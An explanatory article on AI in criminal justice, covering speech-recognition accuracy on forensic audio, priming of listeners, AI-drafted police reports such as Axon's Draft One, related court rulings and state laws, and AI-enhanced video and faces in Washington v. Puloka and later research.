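*Automatic speech recognition and the transcription of indistinct forensic audio* (Loakes, 2024) tested eight commercial systems on the kind of sound a hidden microphone might pick up. The recording was 44 seconds of a band rehearsal that one of the musicians had streamed from an iPhone. Four people speak 116 words in total, often at once, over instruments and at varying distances from the phone. One of the speakers confirmed the correct transcript, which is rarely possible in a real case.

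Whisper did best, with a word error rate of 50%. Sonix transcribed a question about giving a hand signal as "How are you gonna go through this with the High Court, huh?" Whisper transcribed a remark about a drum fill as "What about not being comfortable with my weight?" on one attempt and got it nearly right on another, depending on the software version and whether Loakes supplied a WAV or an MP3 file. On eight seconds of clear speech, two systems got every word right.

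One short recording can't support a general error rate, and the systems date from 2023. But people also struggle with recordings this poor. Loakes reports an experiment in which 40 people transcribed a section of the same rehearsal, and the best 11 got between 50% and 62% of it right. Whisper got about half of its passage right, so it was already close to a good human transcriber. These results are a reason to distrust any transcript of a bad recording, whether a person or software made it.

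Police interviews are usually much clearer, and Harrington thinks software could produce a first draft of them for a person to correct. Loakes summarises Harrington's 2023 comparison of commercial systems on two accents, with and without added noise. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley later tested a version of Whisper on the speech of 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester who speak Punjabi English (*Automatic transcription in policing contexts*).

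| System | Speakers | Recording | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Transcribe | Standard southern British | Studio | 13.9% |
| Amazon Transcribe | Standard southern British | Studio, noise added | 15.4% |
| Rev AI | West Yorkshire | Studio, noise added | 42.5% |
| CrisperWhisper | Punjabi English, Bradford and Leicester | Research interviews | 10.3% |
| Whisper (June 2023) | Australian | Band rehearsal | 50% |

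A weaker system, the accent and the noise all contributed to the 42.5%. Harrington found more errors for West Yorkshire speakers than for southern ones, and typical mistakes included "moody" for "muddy". But accent doesn't explain everything, since Amazon's system had error rates from 11.2% to 33% when Harrington and a colleague ran it on 99 men with the same southern accent. Noise is still a problem for Whisper too. In Zolkepli's tests, its large-v3 model got 3.5% of words wrong on clean English read aloud and 34.5% on speech mixed with noise.

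The Bradford and Leicester study is more useful to police than the others because the researchers also sorted the errors by how misleading they were. About 60% were substitutions, and 32.4% of those changed the meaning but still made sense in the sentence. With an overall error rate of 10.3%, such errors make up about 2% of all the words spoken (10.3% × 60% × 32.4%), or about 40 words in a 2,000-word interview. A person reading the transcript without hearing the recording would have little chance of spotting them.

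### Checking a transcript by ear

Correcting a transcript while listening to the recording works less well than it seems, because reading words changes what a listener hears. Psychologists call this effect priming.

Helen Fraser, a linguist who has studied the effect for years, took her best-known example from a murder case in New Zealand. In 1994 David Bain phoned the emergency services to say he had found his family dead, and the following year a jury convicted him of murdering them. Before his retrial in 2009, a police officer digitising the call thought he heard "I shot the prick" in four seconds of heavy breathing where nobody had noticed anything before. Phonetics experts for both sides agreed that the officer was wrong, the court cut the four seconds from the recording, and the jury acquitted Bain.

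*Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming* (Fraser and Kinoshita, 2021) reports a later experiment in which 50 students listened to part of the call. At first the researchers gave no hint about the four seconds, and nobody heard "I shot the prick". Nineteen heard no words at all. The researchers then told half the students that some people heard that phrase, and about half of those students now heard it too, nearly all of them with some confidence. The other students were first given the suggestion "I can't breathe", and 84% accepted it. When the researchers then suggested "I shot the prick", about half of them accepted that instead, although the two phrases have almost no sounds in common.

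The students had good hearing, knew they were in an experiment about perception and could replay the clip as often as they liked. Jurors have fewer of these advantages, and they know what the defendant is accused of. An earlier study with 190 people, *Interpretation of a Crisis Call* (Fraser, Stevenson and Marks, 2011), included the story of the murders. Many participants kept hearing the phrase after learning that the transcript was wrong, and it affected their verdicts.

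Clear speech is much harder to mishear than heavy breathing, but Harrington's group found a similar weakness when they asked people to correct automatic transcripts. In one recording the speaker said "But yeah, no" and the software wrote "Yeah I know", which turns a denial into an acknowledgement. Only 40% of participants corrected it.

Software has one advantage over the officer in the Bain case, because it doesn't start with a theory about who committed the crime. Harrington reports a case in which police thought two men were discussing drug weights, but an expert found that they were talking about how much they could lift in the gym. A recogniser isn't primed for drug talk unless a user primes it. An officer could do this in Whisper by listing drug slang, since it lets users supply words that it often transcribes wrongly.

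To avoid bias, forensic transcribers start with no information about the case and write several drafts before they learn any. An officer could adopt part of this method by listening to the important passages before reading the automatic transcript. Experts take 60 to 100 times the length of an indistinct recording to transcribe it, so one unclear minute can take more than an hour. Checking the software's transcript would therefore use up most of the time it saves.

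### Transcripts in court

American courts generally treat the recording as the evidence and the transcript as an aid to following it. The judge usually tells jurors to rely on what they hear if the two differ. Australian judges give a similar warning, known as the aide memoire instruction. The lawyers try to agree on one transcript, and if they can't, the jury may receive each side's version.

Fraser and Kinoshita argue that these safeguards depend on the hearing of people who have already read the transcript. Offering two versions didn't help their students much. Of those who heard the wrong phrase first, 68% later accepted "I can't breathe", compared with 84% of those who heard it first. Harrington adds that jurors need a transcript because they can't make out the words, so they are badly placed to judge whether it is right. She wants independent experts to settle disputes before the trial.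 In England and Wales, however, the forensic science regulator's mandatory code doesn't yet cover the experts who do this work.

When a recording is clear, the traditional approach of checking the transcript against it can succeed. In *United States v. Smith*, a child exploitation case in Michigan, the government supplied an unverified automatic transcript of a police interview, which quoted the suspect as saying "But I need to have an attorney here." If he had said that, he could have argued that the detectives should have stopped questioning him. Judge Terrence Berg listened to the recording and found that the suspect had asked, "Do I need to have an attorney here?" Police may continue after an ambiguous remark about a lawyer, so in June 2026 Berg refused to suppress the interview (eDiscovery Today, *AI-Generated Transcript Mistake Doesn't Impact Court Ruling*, 2026). The one-word error,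 which favoured the defendant, was found because the line was important enough for a judge to check.

Translation removes much of this protection, because jurors who don't speak the language can't compare the English with the recording. Federal courts commonly tell even jurors who do speak it to accept the English version in evidence, so that all jurors base their decision on the same evidence. An interpreter must be qualified and swear to translate truthfully, which software can't do.

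In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), a state trooper in Kansas used Google Translate to ask a Spanish-speaking driver for permission to search his car, and found cocaine and methamphetamine. The translated question could mean "Can I find the car?" The court excluded the drugs because the government had not shown that the driver understood and freely agreed to the search.

Official court records can contain software errors too. In July 2026 an Indiana appeals judge, Paul Felix, wrote that the transcript of a trial over a fatal overdose contained mistakes like those generative AI makes, according to 404 Media's *A Court Reporter Submitted AI-Generated Errors in Official Court Transcript, Judge Says*. Appeal judges rely heavily on the transcript, so a mistake that reads naturally could end up in their ruling.

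Police in England and Wales used to write up suspect interviews afterwards from notes and memory. *For the Record*, a linguistic study of interview records, describes how miscarriages of justice exposed some of those accounts as fabricated. The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 led to compulsory audio recording, but courts often have somebody read the transcript aloud instead of playing the recording. At a hearing published by UK Parliament, Lord Blencathra asked police witnesses why this happens even when the recording is very good. Harrington recommends giving jurors headphones, a quiet room and software that plays the passage they are reading, and making the recording available again while they deliberate.

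## Police reports drafted by AI from body-camera audio

Officers have traditionally written reports from memory and notes. Axon's Draft One, launched in April 2024, transcribes body-camera audio and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a first-person account, which the officer corrects and signs. According to Ferguson's *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025), prosecutors and judges depend on that account when they decide on charges, detention and plea offers, and it is often the only official record of what happened.

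### From recording to signature

When an officer stops recording, the camera uploads the audio and Axon's software transcribes it. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the officer can ask for a draft five minutes later. The officer picks one or more recordings, enters the type of incident, the seriousness of any charge and whether police made an arrest, and chooses a length of about 200 to 800 words. The software suggests details that the transcript seems to lack, which the officer can type or dictate. A language model then writes the draft.

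Draft One works from audio alone, so a knife on a table or the smell of alcohol gets into the draft only if somebody mentions it. Axon advises officers to describe aloud what they see and to repeat what people tell them. This makes the drafts fuller, but it also makes the officer's commentary part of the source material. If an officer calls out that a man is reaching for a weapon, the transcript will contain those words whether or not he was. The software supports only English, and Axon tells officers who speak another language at the scene to translate aloud, so the draft depends on their translation.

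The officer edits the draft with the transcript alongside, then types their name under a statement. In the default wording, the officer states that they have reviewed the report in detail, believe it matches their recollection and are willing to testify to its accuracy. The officer then pastes the text into the department's records system or, in Axon's own system, submits it to a supervisor.

Axon offers several safeguards, and departments control most of them.

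| Safeguard | What it does | Department's control |
|---|---|---|
| Marked gaps | The officer must fill in or remove each bracketed gap before submitting | Axon's guide lists no off switch |
| Signed statement | The officer types their name to vouch for the report | Can rewrite the statement |
| Blocked incidents | Draft One won't write drafts for felonies or arrests | On by default, can switch off |
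| Planted errors | The officer must find and delete absurd sentences | Optional |
| Minimum editing | The officer must change 10% to 40% of the words | Optional, can reduce to a warning |
| AI label | A header or footer identifies the report as AI-drafted | Optional, and officers can delete it |
| Kept first draft | Axon stores the unedited draft | Off by default |

Some of these safeguards are easy to satisfy without checking anything, even when they are on. Moving or deleting words counts towards the minimum edit, so an officer could meet a 10% requirement on a 400-word draft by cutting 40 words. An officer can also copy up to half of a draft, in small pieces, before having to sign. If the software blocks a draft because of the incident type, the officer can enter a different type and try again. The log records both attempts, but that helps only if a supervisor reads it.

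When a department creates a new category of user, people in it can by default read transcripts and generate drafts but can't watch the recordings until an administrator allows it, which makes the drafts harder to check.

### The frog and the extra officer

In Heber City, Utah, an officer's body camera picked up Disney's *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background, and AI software wrote a report saying the officer had turned into a frog. The department was trying Draft One and a rival product, Code Four. Sergeant Rick Keel told a local television station, "That's when we learned the importance of correcting these AI-generated reports" (SmarterArticles, 2026, *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials*). The department kept using AI and added more review.

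The frog error was harmless because no reader would believe it. Prosecutors near Seattle saw a more dangerous error in an otherwise excellent report, which mentioned an officer who was not at the scene. A reviewer who didn't check who was there would have no reason to doubt it. Many transcription errors, such as a missing "not", are just as hard to notice once the model has written them into a fluent paragraph. The model can also misread a correct transcript, for example by reporting "yeah" as agreement when the person only meant that they were listening.

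The errors that Axon plants in drafts are as obviously absurd as the frog. One example in its guide is a spy network of highly trained squirrels. Deleting that sentence shows that the officer looked at the page, but it is little evidence that the officer would have noticed a plausible error, such as the mention of a colleague who wasn't there.

### Time saved and quality

Axon's publicity for Draft One quoted an officer who said colleagues using it spent 82% less time writing reports. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) tested the claim in Manchester, New Hampshire. After registering their analysis plan, the researchers randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write as usual. For each of 755 reports, they measured the minutes between the officer opening it in the records system and sending it for review.

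On average, the Draft One group took about 30 minutes less per report, but the standard error was 40 minutes, so the difference could easily be due to chance. A few reports that stayed open for a very long time distorted the average. When the researchers dropped the longest 5%, the other group took 47 minutes and the Draft One group took three minutes longer, which was not a significant difference either. An analysis on a logarithmic scale, which gives extreme cases less weight, produced a 95% confidence interval from about 20% faster to 20% slower with Draft One. A comparison of 6,084 reports over a full year also found no significant time saving.

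The trial is good evidence that the software does not cut the total time officers spend on a report by 82%. It is weaker evidence about the time spent on the narrative alone, because the measured time also included the forms that officers fill in for every witness and piece of property. The trial covered one department, and the software ran on GPT-4, which newer models have since surpassed.

Later evidence on speed has also been disappointing. EFF reports that police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after three months because reviewing the drafts used up the time saved in writing them. According to the ACLU, the American civil liberties organisation, a 2025 study found that a different tool added 18.5 minutes per incident. Code Four still advertises an average time saving of 65%.

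The evidence on report quality is conflicting. Axon had 24 outside experts compare reports without knowing which ones involved Draft One. According to Axon's *Draft One* study overview, the experts rated the AI-assisted reports better on terminology and coherence and about the same on completeness, neutrality and objectivity. The overview did not list accuracy among the qualities rated.

In *A Good College Essay but a Bad Police Report* (2026), Adams and several colleagues gave 92 police supervisors 80 reports, 20 of them written with Draft One. The supervisors had approved reports for about 22 years on average, but they identified the AI-assisted ones no better than chance. They rated those reports no better than the others overall and significantly worse on accuracy, equivalent to a drop from the 50th percentile to about the 36th.

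This result deserves some caution because the supervisors scored how accurate a report seemed rather than counting its mistakes against the footage. They also rated five qualities, and the p-value for accuracy was 0.038. If Draft One made no difference and the five ratings were independent, at least one would have a p-value that low about one time in six. The supervisors' failure to identify AI-assisted reports is more worrying for departments that rely on supervisors to catch the software's errors.

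### The missing first draft

The best way to find the software's errors is to compare its first draft with the officer's final version, but this was normally impossible until December 2025. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), a digital-rights group, studied police records and Axon's manuals and found that Draft One kept neither the original draft nor the officer's edits. The draft disappeared when the officer pasted the text elsewhere and closed the window.

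An Axon product manager said at a public discussion that Draft One deliberately does not save its drafts, because the company did not want to "create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. A defence lawyer might ask for a draft that differs from the signed report, and prosecutors might have to hand it over. A colleague added that nobody expects an officer using a word processor to save every version. EFF replied that a report typed in a word processor has one author, whereas a Draft One report has two. This is a good answer, because an officer can at least be questioned about words they chose themselves.

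Departments also struggled to identify which reports involved the software. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they couldn't produce a list. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 such reports from a period of about four months, but only because it required a disclosure that staff could search for. Axon's current guide describes a report that shows a department's overall use of the software.

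Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, objected to the missing drafts in September 2024. In a memo published by GeekWire, chief deputy prosecutor Daniel Clark told police that his office would not accept narratives produced with the help of AI. He wrote that Axon did not track how many errors the software made or how many of them officers fixed, and that officers would miss some of the small ones. An officer might then swear to a false statement and blame the software, but "there will be no draft report to confirm that it was AI".

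Clark was partly trying to protect the police. Prosecutors must tell the defence about evidence that undermines an officer's credibility, so a false report can affect an officer's later cases. Without the AI's draft, an honest officer can't show that they simply missed an error the software made, and a dishonest officer can blame the software for a false statement without anyone being able to disprove it.

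Axon responded to the memo that it had tuned the model to limit speculation and that an officer must edit, review and approve every report. Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025) says King County was the first prosecutors' office in the country to publicly refuse AI-drafted reports. The office was still defending the policy, which covers criminal cases, in April 2025.

Axon now lets American departments keep the first draft, as it was before the officer edited it, if they turn on a setting. It does not save later versions or the notes that the officer typed or dictated beforehand. If the stored draft says that a man shouted a threat, a reviewer may be able to confirm it from the recording, but can't tell from the draft whether the model took the threat from the transcript or from the officer's notes.

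### State laws on labels and drafts

The retention setting followed California's SB 524, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 October 2025. The law gave police agencies until 1 January 2026 to adopt a compliant policy. Any official report written wholly or partly with AI must name every AI program used and state, "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The statement must appear on each page or in the body of the text, according to Public.Law's *Penal Code section 13663*. The officer must also sign the report to confirm that they reviewed it and that its facts are true.

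When police use AI to draft a report, California law requires the agency to keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the final report. The law defines the first draft as the initial text "produced solely by artificial intelligence", according to FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code*. The agency must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI, who edited the report and any footage the software used. The vendor may not sell the agency's data and may share or use it only in limited circumstances.

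SB 524 also provides that an AI draft does not count as the officer's statement, according to LCW's *SB 524 Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI Assisted Police Reports*. This seems fair, because a defence lawyer shouldn't be able to accuse an officer of changing their story when the software wrote the earlier version. The lawyer can still use the draft to ask what the officer corrected and why.

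Utah's law, also from 2025, is narrower. It requires a disclaimer on reports written wholly or partly with generative AI and requires the author to certify that they checked the report for accuracy. It does not require the agency to keep the draft, so readers know AI was used but can't see what it wrote. Other states have left these decisions to police departments. In Wyoming, where police in Casper, Evanston and Sheridan were testing AI tools in August 2026, no law specifically required a disclaimer or a saved draft.

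### The Arizona ruling

At 12.33 a.m. on 29 October 2026, an Arizona state trooper stopped a 37-year-old man on Interstate 10 in Phoenix. The arrest report said that he had been driving at about 100 miles an hour, that his breath smelled of alcohol and that there were several open containers in his car. It also said he had shown six out of six signs of intoxication in field sobriety tests. The man was released after an officer used AI in the report, according to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026).

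The trooper had used Truleo, whose report-writing product competes with Draft One. The report ended with a disclosure that it "was generated with assistance from Truleo AI" and reflected the officer's own observations and recollections. *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026) quotes a further sentence attributing all the facts solely to the officer's account.

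At the man's first hearing, Daniel Fenzel, a commissioner of the Maricopa County Superior Court, had to decide whether there was probable cause for the arrest. He said the court was "unable to meaningfully weigh whether the factual allegations made in the narrative" came wholly or partly from generative AI, and so could not determine probable cause "at this time". He ordered the man's release but left the case open for the prosecution to continue, although some headlines said he had thrown it out. The man still faces charges of drink-driving, speeding and having an open container, and he failed to appear at his next hearing on 12 November.

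Raul Garcia, a lawyer for the state police, replied that department policy allows AI only as an aid and that the trooper remains the author. Troopers must check each draft against body-camera footage and other evidence before a supervisor reviews it. Sean Harrington, who directs an AI and law laboratory at Arizona State University, told The Phoenix Focal that the reasoning "didn't really seem to hold water" (*Maricopa County Judge Tosses DUI Case After Trooper's AI-Written Report*, 2026). He said that no rule prohibits an officer from drafting a probable cause statement with AI and that the officer remains responsible for the facts in it.

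Sean Harrington's objection is legally persuasive. Courts routinely find probable cause based on an officer's word, and this trooper had vouched for every fact. But Fenzel's question was reasonable, because the disclosure did not explain what the software had contributed and he had no draft to compare with the report.

Fenzel returned to the issue in a domestic violence case from Gilbert, a Phoenix suburb, where an officer had used Draft One. He found no probable cause for felony aggravated assault, mainly for reasons unrelated to AI: the narrative described no specific threat and said that the suspect had not moved towards the alleged victim. He found probable cause for two lesser charges, but wrote that the evidence had limited weight because he knew so little about how much the AI had contributed. By default, Draft One does not write reports about arrests, so Gilbert police had presumably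 changed that setting.

County prosecutors had already offered agencies a model disclosure. Their police liaison, Tom Van Dorn, emailed it on 10 November, while admitting that his office did not know exactly what judges wanted. It says that the officer used AI "solely as an administrative writing aid" for matters such as grammar and formatting, and that every fact came from the officer's investigation, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026). This may suit an officer who asks a chatbot to tidy up finished prose. But Draft One writes the factual account itself, so an officer who signed the disclosure after using it could be making a false statement about how the report was written.

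The rulings also give officers an incentive not to disclose their use of AI. The man on Interstate 10 went free because the trooper's report disclosed it, and an identical report without the disclosure would probably have been accepted. If judges discount labelled reports, officers in states without a labelling law have a reason to omit the label. A saved draft would give judges something better to assess, although a commissioner with many first hearings may not have time to read it.

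### The report as the officer's memory

Officers may testify a year or more after an arrest, and they commonly reread their reports first. Under the federal rules of evidence, a lawyer can show a report to a witness whose memory has failed. If that doesn't help, the lawyer may be able to read the relevant part to the jury, provided the witness made or adopted the report while the events were fresh in their memory and it accurately reflects what they knew.

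When an officer writes a report from memory, the court can compare it with the recording. If the two agree, each supports the other. If they differ, the defence can ask why, and the answer may show that the officer misremembered, exaggerated or lied. A report drafted from the recording will usually agree with it, so their agreement is weak evidence of what the officer remembers. Omissions are also harder to interpret. If an officer leaves an alleged threat out of a report written from memory, a jury may doubt that the threat happened, but a model might omit or include it for reasons unrelated to the officer's memory.

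The draft can also make it appear that the officer knew something they didn't. Some users like that the software captures speech an officer did not notice or does not remember, according to the US Justice Department's COPS Office. This makes a fuller record of the encounter, but probable cause depends on what the officer knew at the time of the arrest. If the microphone caught a passenger mentioning drugs and the officer didn't hear it, the remark can't justify the arrest, though it may seem to in a first-person report.

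Reading the draft can change what the officer remembers. The students heard "I shot the prick" in heavy breathing after somebody suggested the words, and an officer who reads a fluent account of the incident gets a much longer suggestion. The officer may later sincerely repeat a mistaken detail in court, and cross-examination is poorly suited to exposing sincere mistakes. The ACLU considers this contamination of memory unsolvable even in theory. Officers could reduce it by recording their own account before reading the transcript or the draft. Draft One lets officers dictate details before it writes the report, but Axon does not store the dictation.

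## AI-enhanced video in Washington v. Puloka

Enhancement software can add detail to a picture by filling in what usually appears with the material it has, much as a language model can add detail to a police report. In March 2024 a judge in King County, Washington, refused to let the defence show a murder jury video enhanced this way. The ruling appears to be the first in the United States on the practice.

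The case arose from a fight outside a sports bar in Des Moines, near Seattle, in September 2021. Prosecutors alleged that Antoine Matthews swung once at Joshua Puloka, who fell backwards, started shooting and continued as Matthews ran away. Matthews and two bystanders died, according to Kent Reporter's *SeaTac man sentenced to life in 2021 Des Moines triple murder*. Puloka said he had acted in self-defence. A witness had filmed about ten seconds of the shooting on an iPhone, and the defence claimed the video would show Puloka trying to calm things down before he fired.

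### The two experts

Brian Racherbaeumer, a videographer and filmmaker, had processed the clip for the defence with Topaz Video AI, a commercial program, and then with Adobe Premiere Pro. He said the original was blurred and blocky and that Topaz had added sharpness and smoother edges. He had no forensic training and had never claimed any. He did not know what videos Topaz's developers had trained it on or whether it used generative AI. He agreed that its algorithms were "opaque and proprietary".

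The prosecution called Grant Fredericks, a certified forensic video analyst, who testified that Topaz had multiplied the number of pixels in each frame by about 16, changed the shapes and colours of objects, and both added and removed information. He said it had also destroyed evidence about how the phone stored the video. Compressed video keeps only some frames whole and records the others as changes from their neighbours. An analyst who knows which frames are which can judge whether a detail comes from that instant or from a nearby frame. Fredericks said nobody could do this with the Topaz version.

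According to CaseBriefsCo's *State v. Puloka*, a second defence expert, Matt Nodel, could base his testimony on the original clip. Puloka's lawyers therefore didn't need the sharpened version to present their account of the shooting to the jury.

### Recorded pixels and predicted pixels

Ordinary video adjustments work from what the camera recorded. Brightening a frame raises its pixel values by a fixed rule, and cropping removes some pixels. Enlarging a frame requires new pixels, which conventional software calculates from the recorded ones by interpolation. The nearest-neighbour method copies each recorded pixel into a block. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four closest pixels, so a new pixel a quarter of the way from a value of 100 to a value of 140 gets 110. Bicubic interpolation fits a smooth curve through 16 pixels. Anyone with the original can repeat the calculation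 and get the same picture.

Developers typically build an AI upscaler by shrinking or blurring sharp images and training a neural network to restore the originals. Given a blurred face, the network fills in detail that resembles the faces it trained on.

Suppose a distant camera records a face as 10 by 10 pixels, and software enlarges it to 40 by 40. The camera recorded only 100 values, but the new picture has 1,600. Each recorded value is roughly the average of a 4 by 4 patch in the larger picture. A patch that averages 120 might be 120 throughout, like smooth skin, or half 90 and half 150, split left to right like the side of a nose or top to bottom like the edge of an eyebrow. Many different faces would therefore shrink to the same small picture, and the upscaler displays one of them.

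This enlargement has the same ratio as the one in Puloka's case. Bicubic interpolation would have added just as many pixels, so the factor of 16 was not itself the problem. AI enhancement differs from interpolation in where the values of the added pixels come from.

More realistic output can also be less accurate. In the example, suppose a pixel is equally likely to be 90 or 150. Software that writes 120 is always wrong by 30, so its average squared error is 900 and the picture is blurry. Software that picks 90 or 150 at random produces a sharp picture, but it is wrong by 60 half the time, so its average squared error is 1,800. Resch's *When AI Invents the Pixels*, a guide for defence lawyers, describes a 2024 proof of a similar result for generative restoration in general, which is that perfect realism at least doubles the unavoidable uncertainty.

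### The ruling

Because AI enhancement was a novel technique, Judge LeRoy McCullough applied the *Frye* test, which required the defence to show that the relevant scientific community accepted it. The outcome depended largely on his holding that this community was forensic video analysts, not the filmmakers who widely use Topaz. He found that these analysts had not peer-reviewed the tool, could not reproduce its results and did not generally accept it. The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence, whose members include federal, state and local forensic examiners, had warned that with machine-learning methods it can be "challenging to identify what processes were applied".

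He also excluded the video under two of Washington's rules of evidence. He found that it was not reliable enough to help the jury under Rule 702, and that the risk of prejudice and confusion outweighed its value under Rule 403. In his view, the tool used opaque methods to show what the model "thinks" should be there, and arguing over those methods would have caused a trial within a trial. The jury saw the original clip, rejected Puloka's claim of self-defence and convicted him on 2 May 2024. McCullough sentenced him to life without parole.

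McCullough was right to exclude the video on the evidence he heard. The defence's own expert could not explain the tool, and nobody had tested it on footage like this. But a trial court's decision does not bind other courts, and Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* notes that the original video was important to the judge's decision. A court might find it harder to exclude an enhanced copy if the original were lost. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told KING 5, in *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video*, that courts should treat such material as a visual aid, like an animated reconstruction of an accident. A judge would still have to decide whether the aid misleads.

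*Court Excludes AI-Enhanced Videos from Trial Evidence* (Newman, 2024) reports that leaders of the American Bar Association's litigation section supported the decision but expect courts to accept similar technology eventually. In a *Frye* state, forensic video analysts would have to accept it first, and reproducibility alone should not be enough to persuade them. A developer can fix the software version, the settings and the random numbers so that a program gives the same picture every time, but the picture may still be wrong. Tests on degraded footage for which the true picture is known would be more useful evidence.

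### Tests on faces and number plates

Norman and Farid (2025) ran such tests in *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?*, using 491,414 photographs of 10,575 people. For each source photograph, they built a lineup of six pictures: another of the same person and five of lookalikes. A face recognition program succeeded if it ranked the right person first. Norman and Farid then processed the lineup pictures with one AI tool that turns a face to the front and another that sharpens it, and ran the test again.

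Number plates are easier to enhance because they use a small set of characters in a known layout. *Toward Advancing License Plate Super-Resolution in Real-World Scenarios* (2025) compared general upscalers with ones trained specifically on plates. The results of both studies depended heavily on how people used the tools.

| Material | Treatment | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, ArcFace recogniser | None | 89.5% |
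| Faces, ArcFace recogniser | AI restoration of every lineup picture | 77.8% |
| Faces, ArcFace recogniser | AI restoration only where a classifier predicted failure | 92.8% |
| Low-resolution plates | None | 2.2% |
| Low-resolution plates | General upscalers | 18.4% to 20.2% |
| Low-resolution plates | Plate-specific upscalers | 29.9% |
| Low-resolution plates | Plate-specific upscaler, five images combined | 42.3% |
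| High-resolution plates | None | 85.2% |

Face restoration made recognition worse when it was applied to every picture. The score of a second recogniser, FaceNet, also fell, from 73.0% to 68.7%. Applying restoration selectively gives a real but small gain, which depends on predicting which pictures the recogniser will get wrong. On licence plates, learned enhancement helped a great deal, and combining several images helped more, because each image is a separate recording that adds its own evidence. But the best system still misread more than half of the low-resolution plates.

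Software can also leave a character blank when a guess is too uncertain. *HAT Super-Resolution and a PARSeq+CLIP4STR Voting Ensemble* (Sivarama Krishnan and Sivarama Krishnan, 2026) describes a plate reader built for a competition that awarded two points for a correct character, deducted one for a wrong character and gave nothing for a blank. If p is the probability that a guess is right, guessing raises the expected score when 2p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above one third. The system leaves a character blank when its confidence is below 0.33. That threshold suits the competition, but a detective who acted on every guess above it would sometimes follow readings that were more likely wrong than right. If the penalty for a wrong character were 20 points, the threshold would be about 91%.

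Commercial chatbots reconstruct faces poorly when a large part is missing. In *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification*, Cooper and Farid (2026) had ChatGPT and Gemini remove medical masks from photographs of 91 US senators and compared the results with the senators' official portraits. With a recogniser set to accept one in 100 pairs of different people as a match, 8.1% of the unmasked faces failed to match the right senator. That setting is far too loose for a police search because it would return about 10,000 wrong people from a database of a million. At one in a million, 52.3% failed. Genuine photographs of the same person almost never failed at either setting. When ChatGPT unmasked one photograph 100 times, the results' similarity to the real senator ranged from 0.29 to 0.54, compared with an average of 0.71 for two genuine photographs of the same person.

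Researchers are trying to make upscalers preserve a person's identity. *Personalized Face Super-Resolution with Identity Decoupling and Fitting* (2025) reports that existing methods tend to hallucinate faces when they enlarge an image greatly, and addresses this by tuning the model on other photographs of the same person. This could suit a family restoring an old snapshot, but it is useless for identifying a stranger. Using it to confirm a suspect would be dangerous, because a model tuned on the suspect's photographs would probably produce a face resembling the suspect, whoever was on the tape.

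### Pictures that police publish

In the summer of 2025, police in Westbrook, Maine, unintentionally altered a photograph of seized drugs when an officer asked ChatGPT to add the department's badge to it. ChatGPT generated a new version of the whole picture, with changed packaging and garbled lettering, instead of adding a badge to the original. The officers had access to the original photograph and the drugs themselves but missed the changes, and the department posted the image on Facebook. Readers spotted the mistakes, and the department at first denied that the image was AI-generated, according to PetaPixel's *Cops Use ChatGPT to Edit Drugs Bust Photo, Goes Horribly Wrong* (2025). It then apologised, saying "None of us caught it or realized it," as quoted in Police Magazine's *Maine Agency Apologizes for Using AI to Edit Evidence Photo*.

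In January 2026, police in League City, Texas, published a theft suspect's mugshot that they had sharpened with AI in Canva, a design program, because the original was blurry. *League City police to review policies* (Shay, 2026) reported the change. The department, which had no formal AI policy, began a review and said it had not intended to alter the woman's appearance. But she was accused of thefts in several counties, and shop workers who might later have to identify her could have seen the altered photo first.

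Police in Goodyear, a city near Phoenix, have twice used ChatGPT to turn a sketch based on witness statements into a realistic portrait of a suspect. Neither portrait had led to an arrest when Phoenix New Times published *Goodyear police are using AI for suspect sketches. Experts have doubts*. Mike Bonasera, the officer who makes the images, says the public ignores pencil drawings. Andrew Ferguson, the law professor who wrote about AI-drafted police reports, replied that courts know how drawing works and can judge how much to trust it, whereas "no one knows how the AI works" (Gizmodo's *Arizona Cops Are Now Using AI-Generated Mugshots to Sketch Crime Suspects*).

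### Leads, proof and the witness's memory

Goodyear police call the portraits investigative tools and say they would not base an arrest on them. There is a good case for allowing enhancement on those terms, since detectives already follow up leads as weak as a hunch, and a picture that produces one useful tip may help solve a shooting. The arrangement works well for number plates, because if the software misreads one, the vehicle registry will often show a car of the wrong make or colour, and the detective can drop the lead.

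Faces are harder, because a witness who sees the picture can't unsee it. Suppose a witness remembers a thin man with a beard and a dark cap. A realistic portrait also needs a nose, a jaw and eyes, so the model invents them. A neighbour sees the portrait online and gives police the name of a man who resembles it. Detectives put his photograph in a lineup, and the witness, who has also seen the portrait, picks him out. The tip came from the portrait and the identification may have too, so they may not be independent evidence, even though they seem to support each other.

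The evidence for this risk is indirect. Participants in *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* remembered AI-generated faces better than real ones, which suggests that a published portrait could be memorable. But they had not witnessed a crime, and the experiment did not test whether an invented face replaces a real one in memory. A pencil sketch can also contaminate memory, but it is less likely to be mistaken for a photograph.

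Detectives can protect an identification by not showing the portrait to anyone who might later attend a lineup. This is practical inside a police station but nearly impossible once the portrait is on Facebook. The defence also has to know about the image to ask a witness about it. Resch warns in *Digital Parallel Construction* that police may use AI enhancement to find a lead and leave it out of their reports. A rule that allows enhancement only for leads could make this worse, since prosecutors never have to offer the picture in court. Keeping the original, every output and the settings and giving them to the defence would solve much of the problem.

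### Later rulings on synthetic media

By the start of 2026, Resch had found no published American decision approving generative AI enhancement of trial video. University of Colorado Boulder's *Deepfakes and AI in the courtroom* (2025) describes a report that found American courts lacked clear guidelines for video evidence of any kind, although more than 80% of cases involve video to some degree.

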